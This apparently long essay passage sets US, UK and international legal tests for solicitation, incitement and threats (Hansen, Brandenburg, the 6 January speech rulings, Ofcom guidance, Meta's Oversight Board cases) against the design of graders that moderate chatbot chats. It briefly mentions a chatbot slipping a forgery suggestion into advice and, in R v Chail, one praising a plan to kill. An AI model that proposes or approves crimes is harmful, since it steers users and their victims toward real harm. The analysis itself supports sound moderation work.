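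Hansen argued that the law was *overbroad*, meaning that it banned so much protected speech that courts should not enforce it against anyone. He did not claim that the First Amendment protected his own scam. A federal appeals court agreed that the law was overbroad, reasoning that it would make it a crime to tell a tourist that she is unlikely to face serious consequences for overstaying her visa.

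Seven Supreme Court justices reversed that decision in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, accepted that in everyday English to encourage someone is to inspire them "with courage, spirit, or hope". But lawyers have for centuries used "encourage" and "induce" in the narrower senses of solicitation and *facilitation*, which means helping someone to commit a crime. Barrett compared the word "attempt", which in criminal law requires a substantial step towards the crime, not just trying. She held that Congress had used "encourages or induces" in the same technical way, so a speaker must intend to bring about a specific illegal act.

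This requirement ruled out Hansen's examples, such as a minister who welcomes undocumented migrants into a congregation. The minister does not intend them to break the law. Barrett added that Hansen had not found a single prosecution for protected speech in 70 years.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, dissented. She pointed out that dictionaries often define narrow words with broad ones, as when they define a chair as a piece of furniture. A definition of solicitation may likewise include the word "encourage", although much encouragement is not solicitation. Read literally, the law would cover a grandmother who says she misses her grandchild, if the grandchild then moves to the country illegally, and a college counsellor who tells an undocumented student about a scholarship.

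Jackson also relied on the law's history. Congress removed the words "assist" and "solicit" in 1952, and the requirement that the speaker encourage someone "willfully or knowingly" in 1986. Barrett called these changes streamlining, but Jackson thought Congress had meant to broaden the law. The government had apparently read it broadly too. At trial, it persuaded the judge not to tell the jury that Hansen must have intended the people he advised to live in the country illegally, but it told the Supreme Court that the law did require intent.

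Jackson better explains why Congress kept deleting the words that narrowed the law. Barrett's reading is still defensible, because judges prefer an interpretation that avoids a conflict with the Constitution if the wording reasonably allows it. But Barrett did not really answer Jackson's practical point that the broad words remain in the statute, and most people who read it will not know about the Court's narrower interpretation. Jackson noted that border officials had cited the law to justify a watchlist that included journalists reporting on a group of migrants. She added that a lack of prosecutions is poor evidence about the law's chilling effect.

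### Can anyone solicit a chatbot?

Suppose a man types "Kill my business partner" to a chatbot, knowing that it is software. This is probably not solicitation, because the Model Penal Code requires a request to "another person", and a chatbot is not legally a person, however capable it is.

The answer may change if the user believes that a human hit man is typing the replies. In *Williams*, Scalia held that a mistake about the facts does not excuse someone who tries to arrange a crime, so a prosecutor could at least argue for attempted solicitation. If the user tells an AI agent to email a real hit man, he is soliciting the hit man, and the agent is more like the postal service. If he only asks for a draft of the email, he resembles the man carrying his letter to the post office. If he orders the agent to empty his partner's bank account, the natural charge is theft or attempted theft, with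 the software as his tool.

A company can refuse all these requests without deciding which of them are crimes. A grader can still use the legal elements as questions about the text: whether the user wants something done, whether it is a specific crime, and whether he has named a victim, set a date or offered money.

### Asking for information

Most worrying messages to chatbots are questions. "How do contract killers get paid?" is also a directive in Searle's scheme, but the user is asking for an answer, and giving one is not a crime. A novelist or a worried relative might ask the same question. A user who writes "Find someone to kill my partner" is asking for a crime to be committed.

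A question can still ask for help with a crime. The Code covers requests for conduct that would make the other person an accomplice. If a man tells a pharmacist that he plans to poison his partner on Friday and asks what dose would be fatal, a pharmacist who answered in order to help would be an accomplice, so the question could be solicitation. Without a stated plan, a grader can't tell whether a user who asks about fatal doses is planning a murder or writing crime fiction, and should not label the question as a request for murder.

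The company may still want its chatbot to withhold the dose, but it should record that decision under a separate label so that reviewers don't see curious people and would-be poisoners in the same category.

### A policy against "encouraging"

Many people would write "Flag content that encourages illegal activity" without noticing that "encourages" has both an ordinary and a technical legal meaning, which was the problem in *Hansen*. Read literally, the rule covers a chatbot's accurate answer to a tourist about how rarely the authorities punish people for overstaying a visa, if the answer makes her more inclined to stay. It also covers an essay in praise of civil disobedience. Barrett could appeal to centuries of legal usage to exclude such cases. A language model's training may have covered that usage, but the policy doesn't specify which meaning to apply.

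Replacing "encourages" with "solicits" would make the rule too narrow for some purposes. A chatbot that praises a user's plan to kill someone, as one did in *R v Chail*, has not necessarily requested anything. Solicitation also depends on the speaker's purpose, and courts have no settled way of attributing a purpose to software. A better rule would describe what the grader should look for in the text, for example "the reply urges or approves a specific crime that the user says he intends to commit".

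*Williams* offers a good test for such wording. Scalia explained that a law is vague if it is unclear what fact must be proved, as with laws against "annoying" or "indecent" conduct, but not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to prove. By this test, a rule against "concerning" replies is vague because it doesn't specify what the grader must decide. A rule against replies that approve a crime does specify this, though it may be hard to decide whether a particular reply does so.

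### Who raised the subject

A conversation with a chatbot can produce the same confusion as the Davis tape. For example, a user might complain about his business partner, and the chatbot might reply with several paragraphs of advice on ending the partnership, with a suggestion in the middle that he forge the partner's signature. The user writes, "Good, thanks, that helps". A grader that receives only his last message finds nothing wrong, but one that receives a summary that reads "the user and the chatbot discussed forgery, and the user approved" may conclude that he wanted to commit forgery.

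A grader should therefore record who first mentioned the crime, in which message, and what each short reply seems to answer. In this example, the record would point to a fault in the chatbot, and the company should fix the model before suspecting the user. If the user had proposed the forgery himself and repeated the request after the chatbot refused, the record would count against him.

Written chats are easier to analyse than the Davis tape, because nobody talks over anyone else and the order of the messages is certain. But people skim long replies, so a suggestion's appearance on the screen does not prove that the user read it.

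The first mention can also mislead, as it might have with McCrory. The user may have raised the subject in an earlier conversation that the grader cannot see, or asked leading questions until the chatbot named the crime first. A reviewer should treat the first mention as one piece of evidence about what the user wanted, and check the earlier messages before relying on it.

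## The speech of 6 January 2021: incitement

At about noon on 6 January 2021, President Donald Trump began a 75-minute speech to thousands of supporters on the Ellipse, a park beside the White House. He told them that his opponents had stolen the election, and he ended by sending them to the Capitol, where Congress was meeting to certify Joe Biden's victory. Rioters broke into the building at 2:13 p.m. Trump had not asked any particular person to commit a particular crime, so the law of solicitation fits the speech poorly. Courts have instead considered whether he incited the crowd.

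### Directed, imminent and likely

The American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, decided in 1969. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, was filmed at a rally with a burning cross and several guns. He said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people, and he announced a march on Congress. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, and the justices overturned the conviction. They held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the advocacy meets three requirements:

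- It is *directed to* producing lawless action. The words must encourage such action, at least by implication, and the speaker must intend it.
- The action is *imminent*, so there is little time for argument or the police to prevent it.
- The advocacy is *likely* to produce the action.

In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), a sheriff was clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street when Gregory Hess said something like "We'll take the fucking street later". Witnesses testified that he was not addressing anyone in particular or urging the crowd to return to the street. The Court held that he had at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time". Indiana's courts had relied on his words' tendency to lead to violence, which the justices considered too low a standard.

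*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) concerned Charles Evers and the Mississippi boycott. His warning about broken necks was closer to incitement than Hess's remark, because he addressed several hundred people and told them whom he wanted punished. But the violence in the record came weeks or months after his speech, and the Court held that the First Amendment protected what he said. The justices added that the case would have raised a "substantial question" if violence had followed his words.

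That comment is puzzling, because incitement does not require any harm to follow. The best explanation is probably that later events are evidence of how likely violence was when the speaker spoke. The evidence is imperfect, since a crowd can disperse peacefully even when violence was likely, or riot when it was not.

### What Trump said on the Ellipse

Trump's lawyers rely on an early sentence in the speech, in which he said everyone would soon march to the Capitol to "peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard". He also said they would cheer on brave members of Congress. Politicians often tell their supporters to fight, and at Trump's second impeachment trial, in February 2021, his lawyers played a long video of Democrats doing so.

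Trump's opponents rely mainly on the end of the speech. Nearly an hour after he used the word "peacefully", he told the crowd that they would lose their country if they did not "fight like hell". Soon afterwards he said, "So let's walk down Pennsylvania Avenue." He had already told them that they could not take back their country with weakness, and that they would have an illegitimate president if Vice President Mike Pence did not act.

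Trump's opponents also often quote his statement that discovering a fraud allows people to "go by very different rules". The line is weaker evidence than it seems, because he may have meant the rules for counting electoral votes. In the next sentence he said he hoped Pence would have "the courage to do what he has to do". An angry listener could still have taken the line as permission to break the law.

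### Judge Mehta's rulings

Members of Congress and police officers sued Trump for damages. In February 2022 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, refused to dismiss their claims. He accepted that Trump had not explicitly called for violence, but held that a speaker can incite it by implication.

Mehta therefore looked at the circumstances. Trump had spent months telling supporters that the election was stolen, and some of them had already clashed with police. Others had called online for violence on 6 January, on sites that his advisers allegedly monitored. The rally's permit did not authorise a march. Mehta held that, in that setting, telling people to "fight like hell" just before sending them to the Capitol was plausibly an implicit call for imminent violence. The word "peacefully" counted in Trump's favour but did not outweigh the rest.

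Mehta did, however, dismiss the claims against Trump's lawyer Rudolph Giuliani, who had told the same crowd, "Let's have trial by combat." That phrase is more violent than anything in the passages Mehta held against Trump, but Mehta dismissed the claims because Giuliani had not said where or when the combat would take place. Much therefore depends on imminence, and a grader that ranked the two speeches by the violence of their wording would probably have put Giuliani's first.

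The word "plausibly" matters because Mehta had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. He did not find that Trump had incited anyone.

Trump asked Judge Mehta to reconsider after *Counterman*, arguing that a speaker's intent can excuse inflammatory words but cannot turn innocent words into incitement. In *Lee v. Trump*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 31 March 2026, Mehta replied that *Counterman* was about threats and that no Supreme Court decision tells judges to interpret the words before considering their context. He agreed that recklessness is not enough for incitement.

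Mehta also considered new evidence of intent. Cassidy Hutchinson, a White House aide, had testified to Congress that shortly before the speech she heard Trump demand the removal of metal detectors that were keeping armed supporters out, saying, "They're not here to hurt me." Trump disputes her account. Mehta thought her testimony supported an inference that Trump wanted violence. It is better evidence that he knew some people were armed, because Hutchinson also said he was angry that the rally area was not full, which gave him another reason to let them in.

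Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump over the election, did not charge him with incitement. In his final report, released in January 2025, Smith wrote that there were reasonable arguments that the speech met the *Brandenburg* test. But his office had no direct evidence that Trump intended the full extent of the violence.

Mehta certified the First Amendment question for immediate appeal because he thought there were substantial grounds for disagreement. A separate dispute over whether Trump is immune because he was acting as president has since slowed the lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Delay to Jan. 6 Civil Suits During Bid for Immunity* (2026) reports that Mehta paused most of them in June. According to Law360's *DOJ Says Trump's Jan. 6 Speech Was An Official Act*, the Justice Department has told the appeals court that the speech was part of Trump's official duties.

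Immunity also affects what evidence the plaintiffs can use. At 2:24 p.m., eleven minutes after the break-in, Trump tweeted that Pence lacked the courage to do what was needed. Raw Story's *Trump immunity in question after judge finds tweet 'poured gasoline'* (2026) reports that in July Mehta stood by his view that the tweet was an official act but allowed the plaintiffs to appeal.

### A sociologist's evidence about coded language

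Colorado's courts went further than Mehta. Voters there asked a judge to keep Trump off the 2024 ballot under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars certain people who have engaged in insurrection from holding office. After a five-day trial, Judge Sarah Wallace found in November 2023 that he had incited the attack.

Wallace relied partly on Peter Simi, a sociologist who studies far-right extremists. Simi testified that Trump had for years encouraged or excused violence by his supporters, and that the violent ones had learned to take literally what others heard as ordinary political talk. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Wallace concluded that Trump had developed "a shared coded language with his violent supporters".

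This kind of evidence can be valuable because an outsider may not know how a group understands its leader. But how extremists understood Trump does not establish what he intended, unless he knew how they understood him. The theory is also hard to disprove, because if "peacefully" can be cover for a coded message, a speaker has almost no way to show that he meant the word literally. Simi's evidence is therefore most useful where there is a record of Trump seeing how followers reacted to his earlier remarks and then speaking the same way again.

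In *Anderson v. Griswold* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court upheld the finding of incitement and, by four votes to three, barred Trump from the ballot. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in March 2024 because states have no power to enforce Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment against candidates for federal office. It did not rule on whether Trump had incited the riot.

Before that ruling, the First Amendment lawyer Floyd Abrams defended Colorado's approach. Abrams (2024) argued in *Amicus Brief of Floyd Abrams et al* that judges must consider what a speaker said and did before and after the speech in question, and that excluding this evidence would severely impair their ability to decide incitement cases.

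### "Get 'em out of here"

Another of Trump's speeches had led to a stricter ruling. At a campaign rally in Louisville, Kentucky, in March 2016, he said "Get 'em out of here" five times in response to protesters. Members of the audience shoved three of them, and one was punched in the stomach. The three sued, and a trial judge let their claim of incitement to riot proceed.

In *Nwanguma v. Trump*, McKeague (2018) wrote for a federal appeals court, which ordered the dismissal of a claim that Trump had incited a riot. He held that Trump's words did not amount to inciting a riot under Kentucky law, and that the First Amendment protected them anyway. He could not find "a single word" that encouraged violence, and Trump had added "Don't hurt 'em". In his view, a speaker's intent and the likelihood of violence matter only if the words themselves advocate violence, explicitly or implicitly.

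McKeague did not treat similar incidents at Trump's other rallies as evidence of Trump's intent in Louisville. He also declined to consider a video of the speech because it was not part of the record. The ACLU (2017), a civil liberties group that also thought the speech was protected, observed that Trump said "Don't hurt 'em" with "notably less enthusiasm" than his other instruction, a difference in tone that a transcript does not show.

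The facts explain some of the difference between the Louisville and Washington rulings. In Louisville, Trump said "Don't hurt 'em" soon after ordering the protesters' removal, while in Washington nearly an hour passed between "peacefully" and "fight like hell". A speaker may also lawfully ask for hecklers to be removed. But McKeague's method could have changed the result in Washington, because Trump's words there did not explicitly call for violence either.

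Mehta's method is more convincing because a judge can hardly decide what a speaker implied without knowing the circumstances. But McKeague's offers some protection against hindsight, which makes almost any heated speech look dangerous if a riot follows.

### The Rabat Plan's six factors

Many other countries define incitement more broadly. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office agreed on the Rabat Plan of Action, which lists six factors for deciding when such speech is serious enough to be a crime.

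| Rabat factor | What a court considers | Closest American requirement | Available from a transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | Social and political conditions at the time | Relevant to all three | Very little |
| **Speaker** | Position and influence over the audience | Likely | Only if the text identifies the speaker |
| **Intent** | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | Directed to | Some evidence |
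| **Content and form** | How direct and provocative the speech was | Directed to | Mostly, apart from tone |
| **Extent** | Audience size, reach and repetition | Likely | No |
| **Likelihood** | Whether there was a reasonable probability of harm, including how imminent it was | Imminent and likely | Very little |

The Rabat factors can cover a broadcaster who spends months calling a minority vermin without suggesting that anyone act soon. *Brandenburg* would normally protect that broadcaster, even if the campaign made later violence easier. Like the Rabat factors, Germany's incitement law, which researchers have asked language models to apply, does not require imminent violence.

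Yet Article 20 probably does not cover Trump's speech, because he directed the crowd's anger at politicians rather than a national, racial or religious group. If a court still applied the six factors, his influence, the size of the crowd and the tense circumstances would count against him, while his intent and the content of the speech would remain in dispute. The plan does not specify how to weigh the factors, so it works better as a checklist than as a rule for deciding close cases.

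Neither approach deals well with instructions, such as a bomb-making manual, which can be dangerous without urging anyone to do anything. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action* discusses Justice John Paul Stevens's view that a test designed for advocacy may not suit speech that teaches people how to commit crimes.

### How texts that incite violence are built

Linguists have found that such texts often consist largely of justification. *The Language of Violent Jihad* (2021), by Paul Baker, Rachelle Vessey and Tony McEnery, analysed more than two million words of jihadist writing and compared texts that advocated violence with hostile but non-violent texts and with moderate ones. The writers of these texts used quotation, metaphor, dehumanising language and collective labels to separate "us" from "them" and make violence seem legitimate.

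In *A warrant for violence?* (2024), social psychologists Evangelos Ntontis and colleagues find a similar structure in Trump's speech. They argue that he divided the country into good people and evil elites, described a threat to America's existence, and told true Americans that they had a duty to act. He did not specify what they should do, but he weakened the moral objections to extreme action. They conclude that the speech enabled violence rather than demanding it.

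That describes the speech well, but these features are poor evidence of incitement by themselves, because plenty of campaign speakers warn that the country is in danger and blame an elite. The researchers also knew about the riot when they chose this speech to analyse.

Sometimes a call to violence depends on a reference that outsiders would miss. In 1992 the Rwandan politician Léon Mugesera told a party meeting that Tutsis belonged in Ethiopia and would be sent there by the Nyabarongo river. His listeners knew that killers had thrown Tutsis' bodies into that river during earlier massacres, but a grader without that history might have thought he was describing a travel route. Canada's Supreme Court treated the speech as incitement to murder and genocide when it upheld his deportation in 2005.

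### Facts that a grader would need

From a full transcript of Trump's speech, a grader could find that he blamed particular people, told the audience to fight, asked for peaceful protest, and sent everyone to a named place at once. But these facts establish only that a march was imminent. Whether *lawless action* was imminent and likely depended on the crowd, the weapons, the police and what Congress was doing that afternoon.

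Trump's lawyers warned that Mehta's reasoning would make a rapper liable if he shouted "Fight the Establishment!" and "Fight like hell!" at a concert and fans then attacked security guards. Mehta answered that the rapper had not spent weeks telling fans that the establishment had robbed them, did not know that they had come prepared for violence, and had not sent them to where the culprits were working. A grader might be able to tell from a transcript whether a speaker sent the crowd somewhere, but it would need outside information to determine what he had told them in the preceding weeks and whether he knew they had come prepared for violence.

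A company could give the grader some of that information, such as the date, the location and the size of the audience. Violence would still be difficult to predict, because it rarely follows a speech in which a politician urges a crowd to fight.

The grader also needs the whole text. A 2024 BBC documentary joined Trump's early remark about walking to the Capitol to "fight like hell", which he said more than 50 minutes later, and left out "peacefully". Trump sued for $10 billion. *Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit* (Rutz and Bonavita, 2026) reports that a judge has let the BBC investigate how people interpreted the speech, but not reargue the riot. Software that shortens a long text before grading it could make the same kind of cut unnoticed.

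Hindsight can distort a judgment of the speech even when the full text is available. Mehta deliberately ignored the plaintiffs' allegations about how listeners had reacted to it. As with "86 47", a language model trained after the event was trained on accounts of what followed, so its verdict on this speech is weak evidence of how it would judge a new one. Researchers would learn more by testing it on speeches given after its training, including many that led to no violence.

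Most texts that a chatbot's grader evaluates have no crowd. If a user asks for help with a rally speech, nobody knows yet who will hear it, or whether anyone will. The grader could record whether the draft urges an unlawful act, against whom, and at what time and place, and leave blank whether the speech is likely to produce that act. Whether a chatbot's own reply can incite the user is a separate question, raised by *R v Chail*.

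## Ofcom and Meta: legal tests rewritten for content moderation

Judge Mehta has been dealing with a single speech for more than four years. Online platforms told the European Union that they took about 500 million moderation actions a month in the second half of 2025, according to *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026). Most of these presumably had nothing to do with threats, but there are too many to give each one anything like a trial.

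The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 keeps criminal offences as the test, and companies judge whether a user's post meets it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has written its own categories, which its reviewers can mostly apply without judging the user's state of mind.

### A joke about an airport

In January 2010, snow closed Robin Hood Airport in South Yorkshire. Paul Chambers, who was due to fly from there about a week later, told his about 600 Twitter followers that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I'm blowing the airport sky high!!" An airport manager found the tweet days later while searching online. The airport did not consider it a credible threat but followed its procedure and passed it to the police, who arrested Chambers. A magistrates' court convicted him of sending a menacing message over a public network, and the Crown Court rejected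 his first appeal.

In July 2012 the High Court quashed the conviction in *Chambers v DPP*. It held that a message is not menacing if it would not frighten the people likely to see it. To be guilty, the sender must also have intended the message to be menacing or recognised the risk that it would frighten a reasonable reader. The second of these is close to the recklessness rule in *Counterman*. Someone who meant the message as a joke, even one in bad taste, will rarely have had either state of mind.

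On its wording alone, Chambers's tweet was a more complete threat than Neda Joudeh's wish or James Comey's shells. He wrote that he would act himself, and he named a target, a method and a deadline. The High Court gave more weight to the fact that he had not tried to hide his identity, had given the airport plenty of notice, and had used language and punctuation that did not look like a serious warning. A grader could detect some of these features in the text, but only if its policy required it to check for them.

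### What section 192 requires

Section 192 of the Online Safety Act sets out how a company must decide whether a post is illegal, using the relevant information reasonably available to it. The company must treat the post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. A social media service that knows about such a post must take it down swiftly.

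A post can stay if nothing suggests that the user meant to frighten anyone or knew he might, because the company then has no grounds to infer the mental element. If the company can infer every element of the offence, it removes the post unless something suggests that the user had a defence.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains section 192 in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026). It is an offence to collect or view information likely to be useful to a terrorist, such as a bomb-making manual, without a reasonable excuse. Under the guidance, companies should treat such a manual as illegal unless they have positive evidence of an excuse, for instance that only journalists or academic researchers can see it. Missing context helped Joudeh, but under section 192 a company can judge a user's content illegal because he never mentioned a good defence, and he may not know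 that the content is being judged.

The Act does not express "reasonable grounds to infer" as a probability. Ofcom explains only that the threshold is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. This is a problem when the same words reasonably support two readings, because the Act requires removal if there are grounds for the illegal reading and does not tell the company to choose the more likely one. The Crown Court heard the evidence, applied the criminal standard and still wrongly found Chambers's tweet menacing. A moderator with less information and a lower threshold could easily make the same mistake.

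### A threat under Ofcom's guidance

Suppose the tenant posts "Raise the rent again and you'll be sorry" on her landlord's Facebook page. A reviewer following the guidance first decides whose conduct to judge, normally the poster's. If a neighbour copies the post to warn other tenants, the reviewer treats the copy as new content and considers the neighbour's state of mind instead of the tenant's.

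The reviewer then needs an offence that fits, and the Online Safety Act created one. A person commits it by sending a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm, while intending someone to fear that the sender will carry out the threat, or being reckless about whether someone will fear this. The tenant's words mention no harm, so the reviewer would need other evidence, such as an earlier post about petrol, to infer that she was threatening any. Without that evidence, the conduct element is not met, whatever she intended.

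If the conduct element is present, the reviewer has to infer the mental element. Ofcom concedes that firm conclusions about a user's state of mind will sometimes be impossible and asks for a reasonable inference from the known circumstances. To show why context matters, it explains that a threatening message may amount to a Scottish offence of threatening or abusive behaviour, but not if it was sarcastic or sent as a joke between friends. This instruction would have helped Chambers, although it works only if the reviewer recognises the joke.

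Scottish law also makes the test stricter for users. Recklessness in the rest of the UK usually requires that the person recognised the risk, but in Scotland it is usually enough that a reasonable person would have recognised it. Ofcom adds that a post can amount to a Scottish offence even if the user, the company and the reader are all in England. A company may therefore have to remove a post that its author thought harmless, under something like the objective test that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Counterman*.

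The guidance limits what the reviewer may use as evidence. Information is relevant only if it helps to show whether an element or a defence is present, and companies should process no more personal data than they need. A complaint can help to show that a message caused alarm, but some users make malicious complaints. No outside opinion binds the company except a UK court's. If the airport had reported Chambers's tweet to Twitter under these rules, the airport's view that the threat was not credible would have been useful evidence, but Twitter would still have had to decide for itself.

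Section 192 allows that software may have less information reasonably available to it than a human moderator does. Ofcom has so far taken a "technology-agnostic" approach, listing the same information for everyone. This seems right, because otherwise a company could reduce its obligations by giving its software less to read.

Under the Act, a bot's post is judged by the conduct and state of mind of the person who controls the bot, or who can be assumed to control it. In Ofcom's words, "Bots are not alive, so cannot commit offences". The rule works well for a spammer's program, which does what the spammer wants, but less well for a chatbot that writes a threat its developer neither wanted nor foresaw. The developer probably lacked the required intent, and it may be better to consider the user who asked for the text.

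### Encouraging and assisting crime

The guidance also covers people who help with a crime without committing it themselves, like the driver of a getaway car. They may conspire with others, encourage the crime or assist it. Ofcom considers these offences particularly important where the main crime cannot take place online. For example, a user might urge a friend on a social network to stab someone.

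English law is broader here than the American law of solicitation. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of assisting a crime that he believes will happen, even if he does not want it to. A car salesman who knows that his customer will use the car to rob a bank might have to rely on a defence in England. A moderator therefore has to infer what a user believed about somebody else's plans, which can be harder than inferring what the user wanted.

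Context can make harmless information illegal. A public transport map is normally innocent, but Ofcom treats it as information useful to a terrorist if someone marks an attack target on it. When someone livestreams an attack, reviewers are unlikely to work out the attacker's motives in time, so Ofcom expects them to rely on public order offences instead of terrorism offences. This is sensible, but the offence a company records may then depend on which mental element was easiest to infer.

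The guidance separates illegal content from content that facilitates an offence. For example, an adult chatting to a child may be preparing a crime without having committed one. The company has no illegal post to remove, but it must still consider whether the design of its service reduces the risk enough. A chatbot company could similarly distinguish a user's request for a crime from a reply that would make one easier to commit.

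### Judging intent without a trial

*The Bypass Strategy* (2024) argues that the Act and the guidance encourage platforms to write rules broader than the criminal law, to avoid difficult decisions about intent and defences. The guidance does permit this. A company that bans more than the law does, and enforces its ban properly, has met its duty to take down illegal content. The company then never applies section 192's safeguards, so they don't protect its users.

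Users also have no chance to give evidence before the company decides what they intended. A partial answer is that, as Ofcom points out, the decision has no criminal consequences for the user, and companies need not report illegal posts to the police unless they involve child sexual exploitation and abuse. If Twitter had wrongly deleted Chambers's joke tweet, he would have lost only the tweet, whereas the airport's decision to report it to the police led to his arrest and conviction.

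A rule that ignored intent would be easier to apply but no better, because it would catch more jokes. OSA Network's *Annex D Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* explains that content is not a crime on its own, since the offence lies in what someone does with it, and that the offence's other elements are hard to identify. Section 192 exists because of that difficulty.

These replies are more convincing when a platform deletes a single post than when it suspends or terminates an account. Grimm counts more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations a month in the European data, the vast majority of them by Meta. Losing an account can seriously harm people who depend on it for work or political organising, even if no one charges them with a crime.

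### Meta's broader definition of a threat

The definition in Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy covers any statement or image that expresses "an intention, aspiration, or call for violence against a target". This combines several legal categories. A statement of intent is the core of a true threat, a call to action is closer to solicitation or incitement, and a hope that someone will attack a politician would often be protected speech in the United States. The definition also covers conditional statements. Joudeh's wish and Chambers's tweet would both fall within it, although Meta also recognises in the policy that people casually threaten violence without meaning it.

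Meta then sorts threats by how badly the target could be hurt and who the target is:

| Severity | Whom the rule protects | Does the threat have to be credible? |
|---|---|---|
| **High:** could lead to death | Everyone | The rule sets no separate credibility test |
| **Mid:** could lead to serious injury | Everyone | Only if the target is a public figure or a group not defined by a protected characteristic, such as race or religion |
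| **Low:** less serious violence | Children, "high-risk persons", groups with protected characteristics, and private adults who report the threat themselves | The rule sets no separate credibility test |

Meta makes exceptions for people who quote a threat to condemn it or raise awareness, and for some threats against violent groups. By default, it treats "I hope they kill the terrorists" as not credible. The public policy used to omit the exception for raising awareness, and the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its decisions, criticized the omission in *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024). The Board also wanted an exception for neutral predictions and warnings. The current policy still does not state one, even though a warning does not meet Christensen's conditions for a threat.

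The rule against hiring killers also does not require intent. It covers content that asks for, offers or advocates the services of a hitman, so a reviewer does not have to establish that the user really wants someone dead. The rule is easier to apply than the law of solicitation, but a joke about hiring a hitman could break it.

Meta's rule on veiled threats keeps more of the legal test. Meta removes a coded statement only if it has both a threat signal and a contextual signal. A threat signal might be a reference to past violence or knowledge of someone's home or current location. A contextual signal might be a report from the target, or advice from local experts that the statement could lead to imminent violence.

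Billy Counterman's question about the white Jeep might qualify if Coles Whalen had reported it, because he was implying that he knew where she had been. The posters of abortion doctors would have a good chance of qualifying, since they resembled posters that had preceded murders. A seashell photograph would not qualify just because it alarmed readers with no connection to the president. The two-part rule excludes many innocent phrases, but it can miss a veiled threat if the target has not seen it or is afraid to report it.

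### "Death to Khamenei"

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, whose beard formed a fist gripping a chained woman. The caption used the phrase *marg bar*, literally "death to", about the government and Khamenei. According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), someone reported the post as hate speech, and a moderator removed it as a threat. Meta then stopped the user from creating posts for seven days and from taking part in groups for thirty. Its software closed the user's appeal without anybody reading it.

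The moderator had correctly followed a rule that users could not see. Meta generally allowed "death to" and "I hope X dies", reasoning that death "is not itself a method of violence". But it told moderators to remove "death to", regardless of what else the post said, if the target was on a confidential list of high-risk people, which included heads of state, activists and journalists.

The Oversight Board overturned the decision. Linguists confirmed that Iranian protesters commonly used the slogan to mean "down with Khamenei", and it had been part of protests in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021. The Board considered the Rabat factors and found very little risk of violence. An ordinary user was criticising a repressive government in the days before a planned protest against compulsory headscarves.

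Meta already knew the slogan's political meaning, because it had temporarily allowed the phrase during three earlier waves of unrest. In September 2022, it also allowed Iranians to post "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother", which the Oversight Board considered more directly threatening. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the cartoon as newsworthy but still maintained that it broke the rules. By then the protest day had passed and both restrictions had expired.

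The Board was right about the post, but its reasoning is hard to turn into a general rule. It said that "marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be much more dangerous, because of the religious edict calling for the novelist's death and the recent attempt on his life. It would also expect Meta to remove English calls for politicians' deaths during events like the January 6 riot. A reviewer would have to know the language, the target's history and current events. The Board had help from linguists, social scientists and researchers who had analysed data from the platform, but moderators do not have this help for each post.

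Meta adopted a narrower solution. It explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader* (2023) that its "limited ability to know someone's intent" made such statements hard to judge. From 23 January 2023, it allowed "marg bar Khamenei" in the context of the Iranian protests and began reversing penalties. This exception corrected a known error for one phrase but did not cover slogans in other countries.

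The exception may have had a measurable effect. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) reports that the Board found a statistically significant increase of about 30% in Instagram posts containing the phrase after its decision, but no significant change in Facebook groups and pages. This before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the exception or changes in the protests caused the increase.

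### Two reviewers and "drop dead"

A later case shows that knowing the language is not enough. In January 2024 a Threads user replied to a post about a Japanese political funding scandal with hashtags that included *shi-ne* ("drop dead" or "die"), aimed at Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The reply also called for an explanation to parliament and contained the word "hah". It received no likes, and one person reported it.

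The Oversight Board's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* says that two reviewers who spoke Japanese and understood the country's politics each decided that the reply broke the rules. Experts the Board consulted said that people generally use *shi-ne* figuratively, to express anger. The Board accepted that the assassination of former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 made real threats a serious concern, but found that the reply was not a real threat.

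The reviewers had not even applied Meta's formula correctly. In *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* (2024), Meta explained that it removes calls for the death of high-risk people only if they use the phrase "death to". This limit is meant to leave room for figurative speech. But not all languages distinguish "death to" from "die" as English does, so the rule can depend on how somebody translates a word. It can also miss a sincere call for a politician's death that uses a different phrase, unless another part of the policy covers it.

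Grimm had a similar experience with an automated system at Twitter in 2021. After reading about oil companies' lobbying on climate change, Grimm tweeted about looking forward to their chief executives facing capital punishment for genocide. Software removed the tweet and locked the account within seconds. Twitter banned wishes of serious harm, so the software may have applied its policy correctly. But Grimm argued that the tweet implied a formal legal process, and the first appeal form had too little room to explain this properly. Twitter rejected that appeal and did not answer a second.

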